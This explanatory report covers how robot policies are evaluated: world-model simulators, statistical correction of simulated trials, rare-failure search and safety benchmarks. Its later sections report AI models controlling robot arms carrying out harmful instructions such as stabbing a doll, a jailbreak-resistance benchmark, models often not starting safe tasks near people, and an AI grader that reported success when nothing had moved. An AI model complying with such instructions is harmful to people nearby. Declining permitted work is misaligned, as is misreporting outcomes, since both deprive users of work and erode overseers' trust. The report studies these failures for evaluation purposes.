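A *learned world model* is a video generator trained on recordings of robots and the movements they made. It doesn't need a 3D scene or equations of motion. To run a test, developers give it a picture of the starting scene. The policy takes the picture and outputs a movement, the model generates pictures of what would happen next, and the policy responds to those.

The generator bases new pictures on its own earlier ones, so its mistakes accumulate. They are worst when the robot touches something. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) found that scenes were usually stable until contact, after which objects sometimes disintegrated or changed shape. In a Google DeepMind simulator, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one.

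Google DeepMind based a robot simulator on its video generator, Veo 2. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. The study compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. People watched each eight-second simulated rollout and marked it as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

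The team also edited the starting images and then built the edited scenes in the real world. For the best version of the policy, the simulator correctly predicted that adding soft toys to the table would reduce performance the least, a new background would reduce it more, and handling an unfamiliar object would reduce it the most. Editing can also add hazards that would be risky to set up physically. Told to close a laptop that had scissors on it, the simulated robot closed it without moving the scissors, and the real robot did the same in a test with props.

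Jeon and colleagues tested their simulator, RoboWorld, on eight policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot results. They started each simulated rollout from the first image of a real RoboArena trial, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, scored the 30-second videos from 0 to 5. The 4,186 rollouts took only 100 hours on one H100 chip. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.989. With eight policies, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.94 to nearly 1, so the agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

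The correlation is partly due to the scoring method, since it fell to 0.901 when GPT-4o recorded only success or failure. On the 0-to-5 scale, a rollout earns three points if the object falls apart as soon as the robot touches it, and four if that happens later. A policy therefore gets credit for reaching the right object, even though the video can't show whether it would have finished the task. This is reasonable for ranking policies, because those that reach the right object more often probably also succeed more often, but it doesn't give a success rate. In a check of about 100 rollouts, GPT-4o also gave scores about one point higher on average than people did, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved.

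Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting pictures to look like eight unusual places, including an operating room and an underwater station. The correlation with the same leaderboard, whose scores came from the unedited scenes, was still 0.970. The policies therefore kept nearly the same order when the background changed in simulation, but a hospital would still have no evidence of how well any of them works in a real operating room.

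World models can be much smaller if they cover only one task. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each task on about 600 short recordings, which took one person around six hours to collect. The models run at 15 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card and stay stable for more than ten minutes. A stable video can still be wrong, so the team tested four types of policy on four tasks, from 20 starting positions per task, both in simulation and on the real robot.

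Policies that did better in the simulator also did better on the robot. But the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of the four tasks, whereas Google DeepMind's were too low, so testers can't apply one standard correction to every world model. Wang and colleagues chose starting positions like those in the model's training data, so the results don't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar scene.

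World models vary widely in quality. Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an openly available model from 2025, and found that it ranked policies wrongly and often generated false events when the robot touched objects. RoboWorld, a later model trained on recordings of the same type of robot, did far better.

### Ranking, success rates and single rollouts

Calling a simulator accurate could mean that it ranks policies correctly, predicts a policy's true success rate, or predicts which individual rollouts will fail. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, so a high correlation, which developers often cite as evidence of accuracy, may not support all three.

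Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 40 percent of real deliveries, and in 40, 30 and 20 percent of simulated ones. The correlation is 1 and the order is right, but every simulated rate is half the true one. If the hospital required a 75 percent success rate and relied on the simulation, it would wrongly reject the best policy.

Some ranking mistakes also matter more than others. *Mean maximum rank violation*, which most of these studies report, accounts for this. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all the policies. If the real rates are 80, 78 and 40 percent and the simulator swaps the first two, the result is (2 + 2 + 0) / 3, or about 1 percentage point. If it swaps the last two, the result is (0 + 38 + 38) / 3, or about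 25 points. Ctrl-World's result was 22 points.

Predicting the result of a single rollout is hardest. Even a perfect simulator may be unable to do it, because a policy can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position. If a policy has a 70 percent chance of success from every starting position, it will also succeed 70 percent of the time in a perfect simulator. But a simulated and a real rollout from the same position will have the same result only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time, and the correlation between their results will be zero.

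A simulator's ability to predict single rollouts determines how far it can reduce the number of real trials, even though that ability may seem unnecessary for ranking policies or judging whether one is good enough.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method for estimating a robot's real success rate from many simulated trials and a small number of real ones. It adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining a few careful measurements with many predictions from a model.

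Let Y be the result of a real rollout from some starting situation, and F the result of a simulated rollout from a copy of that situation. The average of Y over all situations is the success rate that the hospital wants to know, and it can be split into two parts:

average of Y = average of F + average of (Y − F)

The first part needs only simulation, so testers can measure it very precisely. The second is the simulator's average error, which they can estimate from n situations that they run both ways. With N further simulated rollouts, the estimate is:

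estimate = (average of F over the N simulated rollouts) + (average of Y − F over the n pairs)

Suppose the ward robot succeeds in 74 percent of 2,000 simulated deliveries. The testers also run 50 deliveries both in simulation and in reality, and the robot succeeds in 70 percent of the simulated ones and 60 percent of the real ones. The estimated real success rate is 0.74 + (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.64.

The robot completed 60 percent of the 50 real deliveries, but SureSim estimates its real success rate at 64 percent. In the simulator, the robot completed 70 percent of the same 50 deliveries and 74 percent of all deliveries, which suggests that the 50 were somewhat harder than average. SureSim assumes they were harder by the same amount in reality, so it adds four percentage points to the 60 percent.

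This estimate is correct on average, however bad the simulator is, because the testers use the pairs to measure the simulator's error and remove it. For this to work, the paired situations must be drawn at random from the same set of situations as the other simulated ones. If the testers paired only the easy deliveries, they would be applying the simulator's error on easy deliveries to hard ones. Even with random pairing, a bad simulator can make the estimate less precise.

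### When the correction helps

The estimate's precision depends on how well the paired results agree. The table below shows three ways the 50 pairs could have come out. In each, the robot succeeds in 30 real and 35 simulated deliveries, so the estimate is always 64 percent. The last column shows how many real trials, without simulation, would give the same precision.

| Both succeed | Only real succeeds | Only simulated succeeds | Both fail | Correlation | Worth this many real trials |
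|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 0.71 | 89 |
| 27 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 0.53 | 56 |
| 21 | 9 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 26 |

The 2,000 simulated deliveries are worth another 39 real ones in the first row, but only six in the second. In the third, the testers would have done better to use the 50 real results alone.

The reason can be found by comparing variances. With n real trials alone, the variance of the estimated success rate is σ_Y²/n, where σ_Y² is the variance of a single real result. With SureSim, it is:

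variance = (variance of F)/N + (variance of Y − F)/n

If the number of simulations is unlimited, the first term disappears. SureSim is then more precise than real trials alone only if Y − F varies less than Y does. If ρ is the correlation between the paired results, the variance of the difference is:

variance of (Y − F) = σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F

When real and simulated results have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is less than σ² only if ρ is greater than one half. With a correlation of 0.7, the testers would need 60 percent as many real trials as they would without simulation. With 0.9, they would need 20 percent, and with zero, they would need twice as many.

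A high correlation with a leaderboard doesn't mean ρ is above one half. RoboWorld's 0.989 is a correlation across the average scores of eight policies, while ρ is a correlation across single rollouts of one policy. A simulator could match each policy's success rate exactly but choose the outcome of each rollout at random. Its correlation with the leaderboard would be 1, but ρ would be zero for every policy. Before paying for thousands of simulations, a hospital should run a few dozen paired trials and calculate the variance of the differences.

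Testers can make the simulator more useful by running each situation several times and averaging the results, which removes some of the chance variation in F. In general, ρ has to exceed σ_F/(2σ_Y), so if averaging brings σ_F down to half of σ_Y, a correlation above one quarter is enough. Badithela and colleagues ran 20 simulated rollouts for each real starting position, moving the object slightly each time.

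Testers can also tune the correction by multiplying every simulated result by a factor λ, which they can set close to zero if the simulator is poor. With the best value, λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F, and unlimited simulation, the variance is (1 − ρ²)σ_Y²/n, which is never higher than with real trials alone. A correlation of 0.5 would then save 25 percent of the real trials instead of none. But testers have to estimate the best λ from the same small set of pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that uses the observed correlation to tune the correction. Its confidence intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value as often as they should, and in the tests they contained it less often as simulated trials were added.

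### How much SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and copied the table, cameras and starting positions into a physics engine. They scored partial progress as well as complete success.

The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team measured how well it handled other objects. They used 60 objects at a time, with five real rollouts for each, and up to 700 more in simulation. Real and simulated scores for the same objects had a correlation of about 0.7. SureSim's 90 percent confidence interval was 16 percentage points wide on average, compared with 18.7 for real trials alone. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, real trials alone would need about 82 objects to match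 SureSim. The team estimates that SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 percent for this policy and over 20 percent for a version of π0 that had learned to put seven kinds of object in a box.

The savings are smaller than the variances would suggest. For the tomato policy, Y − F had about half the variance of Y, which could in theory save nearly half of the trials. Part of the shortfall probably comes from SureSim's intervals, which are valid for any number of trials but have to allow for a wider range of possible values once the correction is included.

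In another test, simulation didn't help. π0 had started from four positions, one of which was difficult both in reality and in the simulator. Without that position, the average score was 0.983 in reality and 0.932 in simulation. These averages are close, but the correlation between paired results was −0.05. The differences between real and simulated results varied twice as much as the real results, and no number of simulations could make the interval narrower than real trials alone did.

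Much of the correlation across the four starting positions came from the simulator correctly showing that one of them was hard. When that position was removed and the robot, policy and simulator stayed the same, the robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict its few failures. A robot that is nearly ready for a hospital will also succeed almost every time, so simulation may replace the fewest real trials when the hospital most wants to avoid them.

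The condition about random samples was also hard to meet in the experiments. No large collection of objects exists in both physical and digital form, so the additional simulated objects came from online libraries. In the test of π0 with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the library ones. SureSim would therefore lower the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. This correction improves the estimate if the library objects are typical of what the robot will meet, but moves it away from the truth if they are just harder.

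Simulation also can't make up for a shortage of real trials when failures are rare. Suppose the ward robot catches no drip lines in a million simulated handovers or in 60 paired real ones. SureSim's estimate of the failure rate is zero, but by the 3/n rule, the real trials alone rule out only rates above about 5 percent. If the simulator doesn't model how a drip line hangs and snags, the simulated handovers provide no evidence that the true rate is lower.

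## How can rare and dangerous failures be found before people meet them?

In most random trials, a good robot does something ordinary. If the ward robot catches a drip line once in 1,000 handovers, 999 of every 1,000 simulated handovers give no information about how it happens. Measuring the failure rate also takes many trials, because the precision depends on the number of failures seen. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that measuring a rate of one in 1,000 to within 1 percent of its value takes ten million simulations, and that measuring it to within 10 percent still takes 100,000.

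Testers can search for failures deliberately. But finding a failure this way doesn't show how often it will happen in service, so they also need to know how their search differed from ordinary operation.

### Starting from records of harm

Records of past crashes are an obvious source of dangerous scenarios, and NIST plans to build a scenario library from crash data. To build one, testers take a crash report, work out where everyone was a few seconds before the impact, and rebuild the scene in a simulator. They put the automated car in the place of one of the drivers, then vary the speeds and timing to produce related cases.

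Injury records can serve the same purpose for robots that work indoors. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used them to build ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind safety benchmark described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* The records came from a US surveillance system in which about 100 hospitals record some 500,000 emergency-room injuries a year, each with a short description. One describes a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

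The team rebalanced injury reports from 2023 so that common injuries didn't crowd out unusual ones. A language model turned the reports into short scenarios, each with an action that a robot might take, and a second model criticised the drafts. Five people then answered safety questions about every scenario, and the team dropped the scenarios on which the five disagreed, leaving 319 written scenarios. The benchmark also has 287 computer-generated videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous.

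A library like this covers only the ways people get hurt without robots, so it is unlikely to contain a learned gripper closing on a drip line. Crash records similarly leave out situations that human drivers handle easily, and an automated car might fail in some of those. Rebalancing also removes the information about how common each accident is, so a robot that fails in 5 percent of the scenarios could fail far more or less often in service.

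### Importance sampling

With *importance sampling*, testers can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and still estimate the real failure rate. They first estimate how often each condition x comes up in service, p(x). They then choose a second set of frequencies, q(x), that makes the dangerous conditions more common, and run n simulations using those. Finally, they multiply each failure by a weight that corrects for the change:

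weight = p(x) / q(x)

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) / n

Suppose the drip line hangs in the gripper's path in 1 percent of real handovers. The testers put it there in half of 1,000 simulated ones:

| Drip line | Share of real handovers | Share of simulations | Weight | Simulations | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the gripper's path | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 25 |
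| Elsewhere | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 25 in 1,000, which is 50 times too high. Random sampling would need about 50,000 simulations to reach the same precision.

That precision depends on the accuracy of the percentages in the first column. If the line actually hangs in the gripper's path in 5 percent of handovers, the true failure rate is at least one in 400, and the simulations would not reveal the mistake. Badithela and colleagues note that the real mix of driving situations is also hard to model, which can bias the resulting safety estimates.

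The estimate also depends on testers correctly guessing where the danger is. The 500 simulations with the line elsewhere had no failures, but by the 3/n rule this rules out only failure rates above 0.6 percent, 12 times the estimate. A single failure in that group would have added 1.98 / 1,000 to the estimate, raising it fivefold. Importance sampling is therefore efficient for failures that testers expect but can badly underestimate the rate of unexpected ones.

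In theory, the perfect q would produce only failures, in proportion to how often each one really happens. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one simulation would be enough to estimate it. But as *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes, testers can't construct this distribution without already knowing the failure rate. In practice, they start with a guess and adjust q towards the conditions that come closest to failure.

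*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied this adaptive approach to a complete driving system on a simulated highway. It counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision ever fell below a threshold, and estimated how often this would happen in normal traffic. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling, which is a useful saving but much smaller than the fiftyfold one in the drip-line example, where the testers already knew which condition was dangerous.

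Another method, *multilevel splitting*, doesn't require testers to guess which conditions are dangerous. Testers might run 1,000 handovers, keep the 100 in which the gripper came closest to the line, and run new variations of those. If a tenth of the runs pass each of three successively closer thresholds, the last being contact with the line, the estimated failure rate is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) found that splitting did better than both random and importance sampling on several traffic rules. Splitting needs a good measure of how close a run came to failure, and it still relies on the simulated traffic being realistic.

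### Letting a program find the likeliest failure

In *adaptive stress testing*, a program learns to make the robot fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the method as a search for the most likely path to a failure. The program controls the robot's surroundings, but not the robot. In a simulated handover, it would set how the patient moves and how noisy the camera images are at every time step. It receives a reward if the robot fails and a penalty for each unlikely choice. Over many rollouts, it learns to cause failures using fairly ordinary events.

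The penalty for an event with probability P is −ln P. Adding these penalties amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the smallest total penalty is the most likely. Suppose the program finds two ways to make the ward robot catch a drip line. In one, the patient's arm drifts to the left in three consecutive steps, each with a probability of 0.1, which gives a combined probability of 0.001 and a total penalty of 6.9. In the other, the patient jerks the arm once, with a probability of 0.0001 and a penalty of 9.2. The program would choose the drifting arm, which is also the failure the engineers should fix first.

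Lee tested the method on a prototype system that warns pilots of collisions, using the method to find the most likely near misses in the air. A variant looks for failures that happen in one system but not another, so a hospital could use it to check whether a software update had introduced new failures.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, found failures more efficiently than an older tree-search program, and those failures were more likely to occur. However, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search,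 it found a wider range of failures.

The failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path to failure. Suppose the program finds a path with a probability of one in a million. If 10,000 other paths lead to the same failure, each with a probability of one in ten million, together they raise the failure rate to about one in 1,000, yet the program need not report most of them.

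If the program finds no failures, either the robot is safe in the simulated conditions or the search wasn't good enough. Testers can get some idea of which by planting faults, for example by making the robot ignore anything thinner than a centimetre, and checking whether the program finds them. A search that misses planted faults gives little reassurance. Finding them all is more convincing, but real faults may be harder to find than the ones testers think of planting, and no search can find a failure that the simulator can't reproduce.

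### Choosing the next physical test

Testers can also search for failures on a physical robot, but they may have time for only 100 trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Testers list the factors that might matter and the values each one can take, and each combination of values is a possible trial. They run 30 trials chosen at random and fit a statistical model to the scores. The model predicts a score for every untested combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The testers then run the trial that should reduce the uncertainty most, refit the model with the new result and repeat.

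One of the models they tried, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions lead to similar scores. It measures the similarity of two combinations, x and x′, as:

similarity = σ² × exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the value of factor i, such as the table's height, and σ² sets the overall scale. The model learns a separate ℓᵢ for each factor, and a small ℓᵢ means the robot's score changes quickly with that factor. The version that worked best in the experiments instead trains several neural networks on the same results, starting from different random values, and picks the trial on which their predictions differ most.

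The experiments used a version of π0 with extra training on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block in it. The team varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the height of the table and the position of one camera. They ran every combination the arm could reach, which took 2,331 real trials of about a minute each. They then simulated the selection process by drawing trials from these recorded results.

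With a budget of 100 trials, choosing trials actively usually took 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to estimate the policy's performance as accurately. The object's position affected performance most, followed by the camera's position and then the table's height. This order might be different for other changes, because the team moved the camera by about two and a half feet but changed the table's height by only an inch.

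This method is better suited to finding broad areas of weakness than rare failures. One hundred trials covered only about an eighth of the combinations in each task. If a reflection made the robot fail at a single position on a shelf, the method would probably miss it, because its model is built on the assumption that neighbouring positions give similar results. The team also ran each tested combination only once, assuming that the policy behaves consistently, so they would usually miss a failure that happens once in 50 attempts at the same position.

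To calculate a success rate, testers have to use the model's predictions for the whole grid, weighted by how often each combination of conditions comes up in service. They can't just average the trials they chose, because the method may have concentrated on difficult conditions.

*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method for choosing which combinations of policy and task to test. The method uses similarities between written task descriptions to help predict results. For instance, a policy that can pick up a cup can probably also pick up a mug.

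### Predicting a failure without running the robot

Testers can sometimes predict which changes to a scene will break a policy before they try any of them. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) starts with pictures from the robot's cameras under normal conditions. An image editor makes one change to each picture, such as turning the table blue or adding a person beside it, and another AI model discards unconvincing edits. The policy then processes each edited picture, and software flags the picture as abnormal if the policy's internal activity differs from its activity on normal pictures by more than a set threshold.

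predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged

The team sets the threshold so that the share of normal pictures the software flags matches the policy's known failure rate under normal conditions. If the policy succeeds 65 percent of the time, the software should flag 35 percent of normal pictures. If it then flags 90 of 100 pictures with a changed table height, the predicted success rate at that height is 10 percent.

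The team checked the method's predictions for two grasping policies under 12 changed conditions, using more than 500 real trials. One policy's success rate fell from about 65 percent to about 10 percent when the table's height changed by a few centimetres, but barely changed when a person stood close by. The method predicted that the table's height would matter much more than the person. Its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for this policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 real trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about nine points. So the predictions for the first policy were about as accurate as the experiment could show, but chance alone does not explain the errors for the second.

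Even rough predictions can help testers and developers decide what to work on. The team collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst. After training on this data, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

The method can't detect changes that don't show up in pictures. A full cup may look the same as an empty one but weigh three times as much. The method also examines only the first picture of each attempt, so it would miss a patient who moves halfway through a handover. And it predicts whether the robot will fail, but not whether the failure will hurt anyone.

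### Does the model recognise danger?

A robot can also cause harm by doing exactly what it is told. If a nurse asks the ward robot to put a hot drink in front of a confused patient, even a perfect handover might be the wrong action. To find such failures, evaluators need to test whether the robot's model recognises a harmful instruction or a hazardous scene.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark. That benchmark and its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, test a model's answers without moving a robot. In the written part of ASIMOV-2.0, the three best models as of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average, but the top models were right only 74 percent of the time about whether an action would increase or reduce the danger. Accuracy was also lower for videos than for text, with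 a gap of 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5.

Another part of the benchmark gives the model a picture and a physical limit, such as a robot that can't lift more than 20 kg, and tells it to point to the objects the robot can handle. The models pointed to at least one object the robot couldn't handle in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. So a model could know a lot about injuries in general and still misjudge what its own gripper could hold. Newer models are much more capable, so these scores mainly show which skills need testing.

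In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that is closer to a test of behaviour. Many robots now have a reasoning model that plans the task and a separate vision-language-action model that carries it out. The benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses to issue unsafe commands, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores.

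Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests whether models resist deliberately disguised unsafe requests, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The article reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for an earlier model. It also reports that with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which checks its reasoning for hazards while the robot acts, safe task completion increased by 43 percent near people and by 33 percent near obstacles. These increases are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 43 percent increase could mean going from 20 to 29 percent or from 65 to 93.

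### Tests in which the robot moves

RoboHarm, a benchmark from the testing company Robocurve, gives harmful instructions to models that control two real robot arms. In September 2026, it tested each of three models 20 times on each of five tasks, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a power bank in a pot of water. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 doll trials but none of the other 80, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. GPT-6 Astra refused two of its 100 trials on safety grounds, neither involving the doll.

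The third model, MolmoAct2, completed only six of the harmful tasks, compared with 34 for Fable and 60 for Astra, because it was less capable rather than more careful. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out that MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words.

The doll results changed in a follow-up. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, gave four of the RoboHarm tasks to six models, again 20 times each and on the same type of arms. This time, Astra refused to stab the doll in most trials. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and Leet and colleagues don't explain it. A change in the model or in the software connecting it to the arms could be responsible. A refusal rate applies only to the set-up tested, so a hospital would need to repeat the test after every update.

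Both tests gave similar results for the less obvious dangers. In the follow-up, no model refused any of the other three tasks more than once in 20 trials, although each task could start a fire or otherwise injure someone in the room. The models may have reacted to the word "stab" or to the doll's human shape. The tests can't show which, because both features appeared in the same task and in no other.

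*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) introduced RoboRisk, which covers a wider range of judgement with 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others are harmless but have a dangerous shortcut, such as carrying a drink over a laptop. In some tasks, the danger appears midway, as when a cat jumps into a basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. Others require the robot to remember something, such as an allergy the user mentioned earlier. People judged whether each run ended in harm, safe success or a safe but incomplete task. Harm includes creating a clear risk, such as moving a knife over someone's hand.

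| Model | Harm in simulation (276 runs) | Harm on a physical robot (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 2 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 2 runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 5 runs |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3 runs |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10 runs |

Each model had only 13 physical runs, so the differences between the best four could easily be due to chance. The table also combines harm from bad judgement with harm from bad control, since Luna and Grok caused some of the harm through unstable movements.

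These percentages are much higher than the harm rate in ordinary service would be, because the team built the tasks around hazards. If one ward job in 1,000 resembled these tasks, Astra's 11.2 percent would mean harm in about one job in 9,000. For a proper estimate, a hospital would need to know how often each kind of hazard comes up on its wards, which would give it the same weights that importance sampling requires.

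Zhu and colleagues also tested a safety system that gives the model written rules and has a second model check each instruction and action. With this system, Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, which consisted of 92 tasks run three times each. If the runs had been 276 different tasks, the 3/n rule would rule out a harm rate above about 1 percent on such tasks. Repeated tasks provide less information, so these runs don't support a limit that low. The same team wrote both the tasks and the safety rules, so the rules may work less well against hazards the team didn't think of.

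On the physical robot, the four best models never safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or handed over a small knife, with or without the safety system. In many trials, the robot didn't begin the movement. In simulation, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined tasks with people present.

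## Why do current methods fall short when people are around the robot?

Most test methods assume that testers can fix the conditions first and then see how a policy performs. This works for a shelf, which stays where testers put it, but people react to the robot, so the policy partly determines the test conditions. For example, a patient in a corridor may step aside, stop to stare, or walk up and pat the robot, depending partly on how it moves.

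### People react to the robot under test

Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025), in *PeRoI*, filmed pedestrians from above at two outdoor sites and collected 18,669 walking tracks, some with no robot present and others with one standing or moving nearby. About 26 percent of people avoided a four-legged robot and 8 percent approached it. With a bulky industrial base, 34 percent kept away and fewer than 2 percent approached. Even a robot's shape therefore changes the situations it has to handle. For a given policy:

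success rate = sum over reactions r of P(r | policy) × P(success | r, policy)

A test against recorded pedestrians can't show how people would react to the robot, because their movements are already fixed. Importance sampling has the same problem, because it relies on how often each situation comes up in service, which a new policy can change.

Suppose the hospital films a corridor before the ward robot arrives, then tests the robot in simulation against the recorded tracks of people walking there. In one recording, a visitor walks down the middle. The robot comes the other way and moves over until their centres are 80 cm apart. The robot is 60 cm wide and she is 50 cm wide, so they pass with a 25 cm gap between them. She follows the same recorded path in every run, and the robot passes her successfully each time.

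A real visitor sees the robot coming. If she steps 60 cm towards the side the robot is steering to, their centres end up only 20 cm apart and the robot cuts in front of her. If the robot brakes until she picks a side, and she waits for the robot to go, neither moves, which roboticists call freezing.

Suppose 100 visitors react as people did to the moving four-legged robot in *PeRoI*. About 66 carry on, 26 avoid the robot and 8 approach it. If half of those avoiding it step to the same side as the robot, and the robot freezes whenever someone approaches, 21 encounters fail. The success rate is 100 percent against the recordings but 79 percent in the corridor. Engineers might fix this by making the robot move over much earlier, so people can see which side it has chosen, but both versions would score 100 percent against the recordings.

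Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, used simulation to measure how much people's reactions matter. They ran each policy 1,250 times among 20 pedestrians who took the robot into account, and 1,250 times among 20 who avoided only each other.

| Policy | Success when people ignore the robot | Success when people respond | Average path when people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
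| Trained among people who respond | 59.5% | 99.2% | 10.7 m |
| Trained among people who ignore it | 97.2% | 100% | 16.2 m |
| Adjusts to its estimate of each person | 95.5% | 99.3% | 11.0 m |
| BRNE, a planner that expects cooperation | 23.0% | 86.8% | 17.8 m |

If testers tried the first policy only among people who make way, they would approve a robot that hits somebody in two of every five runs when people ignore it. The second policy is safe in both crowds, but its route is 50 percent longer when people are willing to make way. BRNE collided in 76 percent of runs when people ignored it. When they responded to it, it seldom collided but ran out of time in 10.8 percent of runs. A robot can run out of time without freezing, so testers should also record how long it stands still.

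Recordings can still be good training material. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, turned walking-tour videos into simulated streets where the pedestrians repeat what they did on film. A policy trained there succeeded in 81.2 percent of runs in Arena, a separate simulator whose pedestrians react to the robot, and in 19 of 20 trials on a physical robot. A version trained among simulated pedestrians who react succeeded in 58.1 percent of runs in Arena. One possible reason is that a policy trained on recordings never learns to rely on people giving way.

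The recordings were less informative as a test. On videos kept out of training, the policy trained on recordings scored 91.4 percent, and another version, trained among pedestrians controlled by a learned prediction model, scored 90.0 percent. In Arena, longer-trained versions of the two scored 81.2 and 70.0 percent. The 1.4-point gap on the videos was almost no indication of the 11.2-point gap in Arena, though the pedestrians may not account for all of the larger gap, because Arena also has different scenery and sensors.

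### People change as they get used to it

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied six blind people who walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, users could ask for room or help themselves, or press a button to have the robot ask. One user had the robot ask 20 percent of the time in the first week and 100 percent in the next two. Another went from zero to 57 percent, then down to 12.5 percent. Results from a single session would have been misleading for both users.

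The users also learned to interpret the robot's movements. One worked out that it shuffled back and forth when it was looking for a way through, so she waited. A software update could make that knowledge wrong. If the new version also shuffled when it was stuck, she would wait even though the robot couldn't get through.

People can adapt to a robot within a single visit. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) found that after about 30 minutes, beginners working close to a robot hesitated less and more often moved at the same time as the robot. A test that uses each volunteer for five minutes measures only how people behave when the robot is new to them. But the robot in this study never failed, so the results don't show how people used to a reliable robot react when it makes a mistake. For example, a patient who has taken 50 blankets from a robot without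 trouble may reach for the next one without looking.

Longer stays also bring situations that the designers didn't plan for. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking, coffee-making robot that spent 12 days in a university building and took 148 orders from 108 customers. Its software was designed for one main customer at a time and treated the speech it accepted as that customer's. But customers came in changing groups, ordered one after another and returned on other days. The robot recognised returning customers by the email address they typed, which was so unreliable that the team had to identify people from video afterwards. A ward robot that confused two patients could give one the other's belongings.

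### The volunteers are not the users

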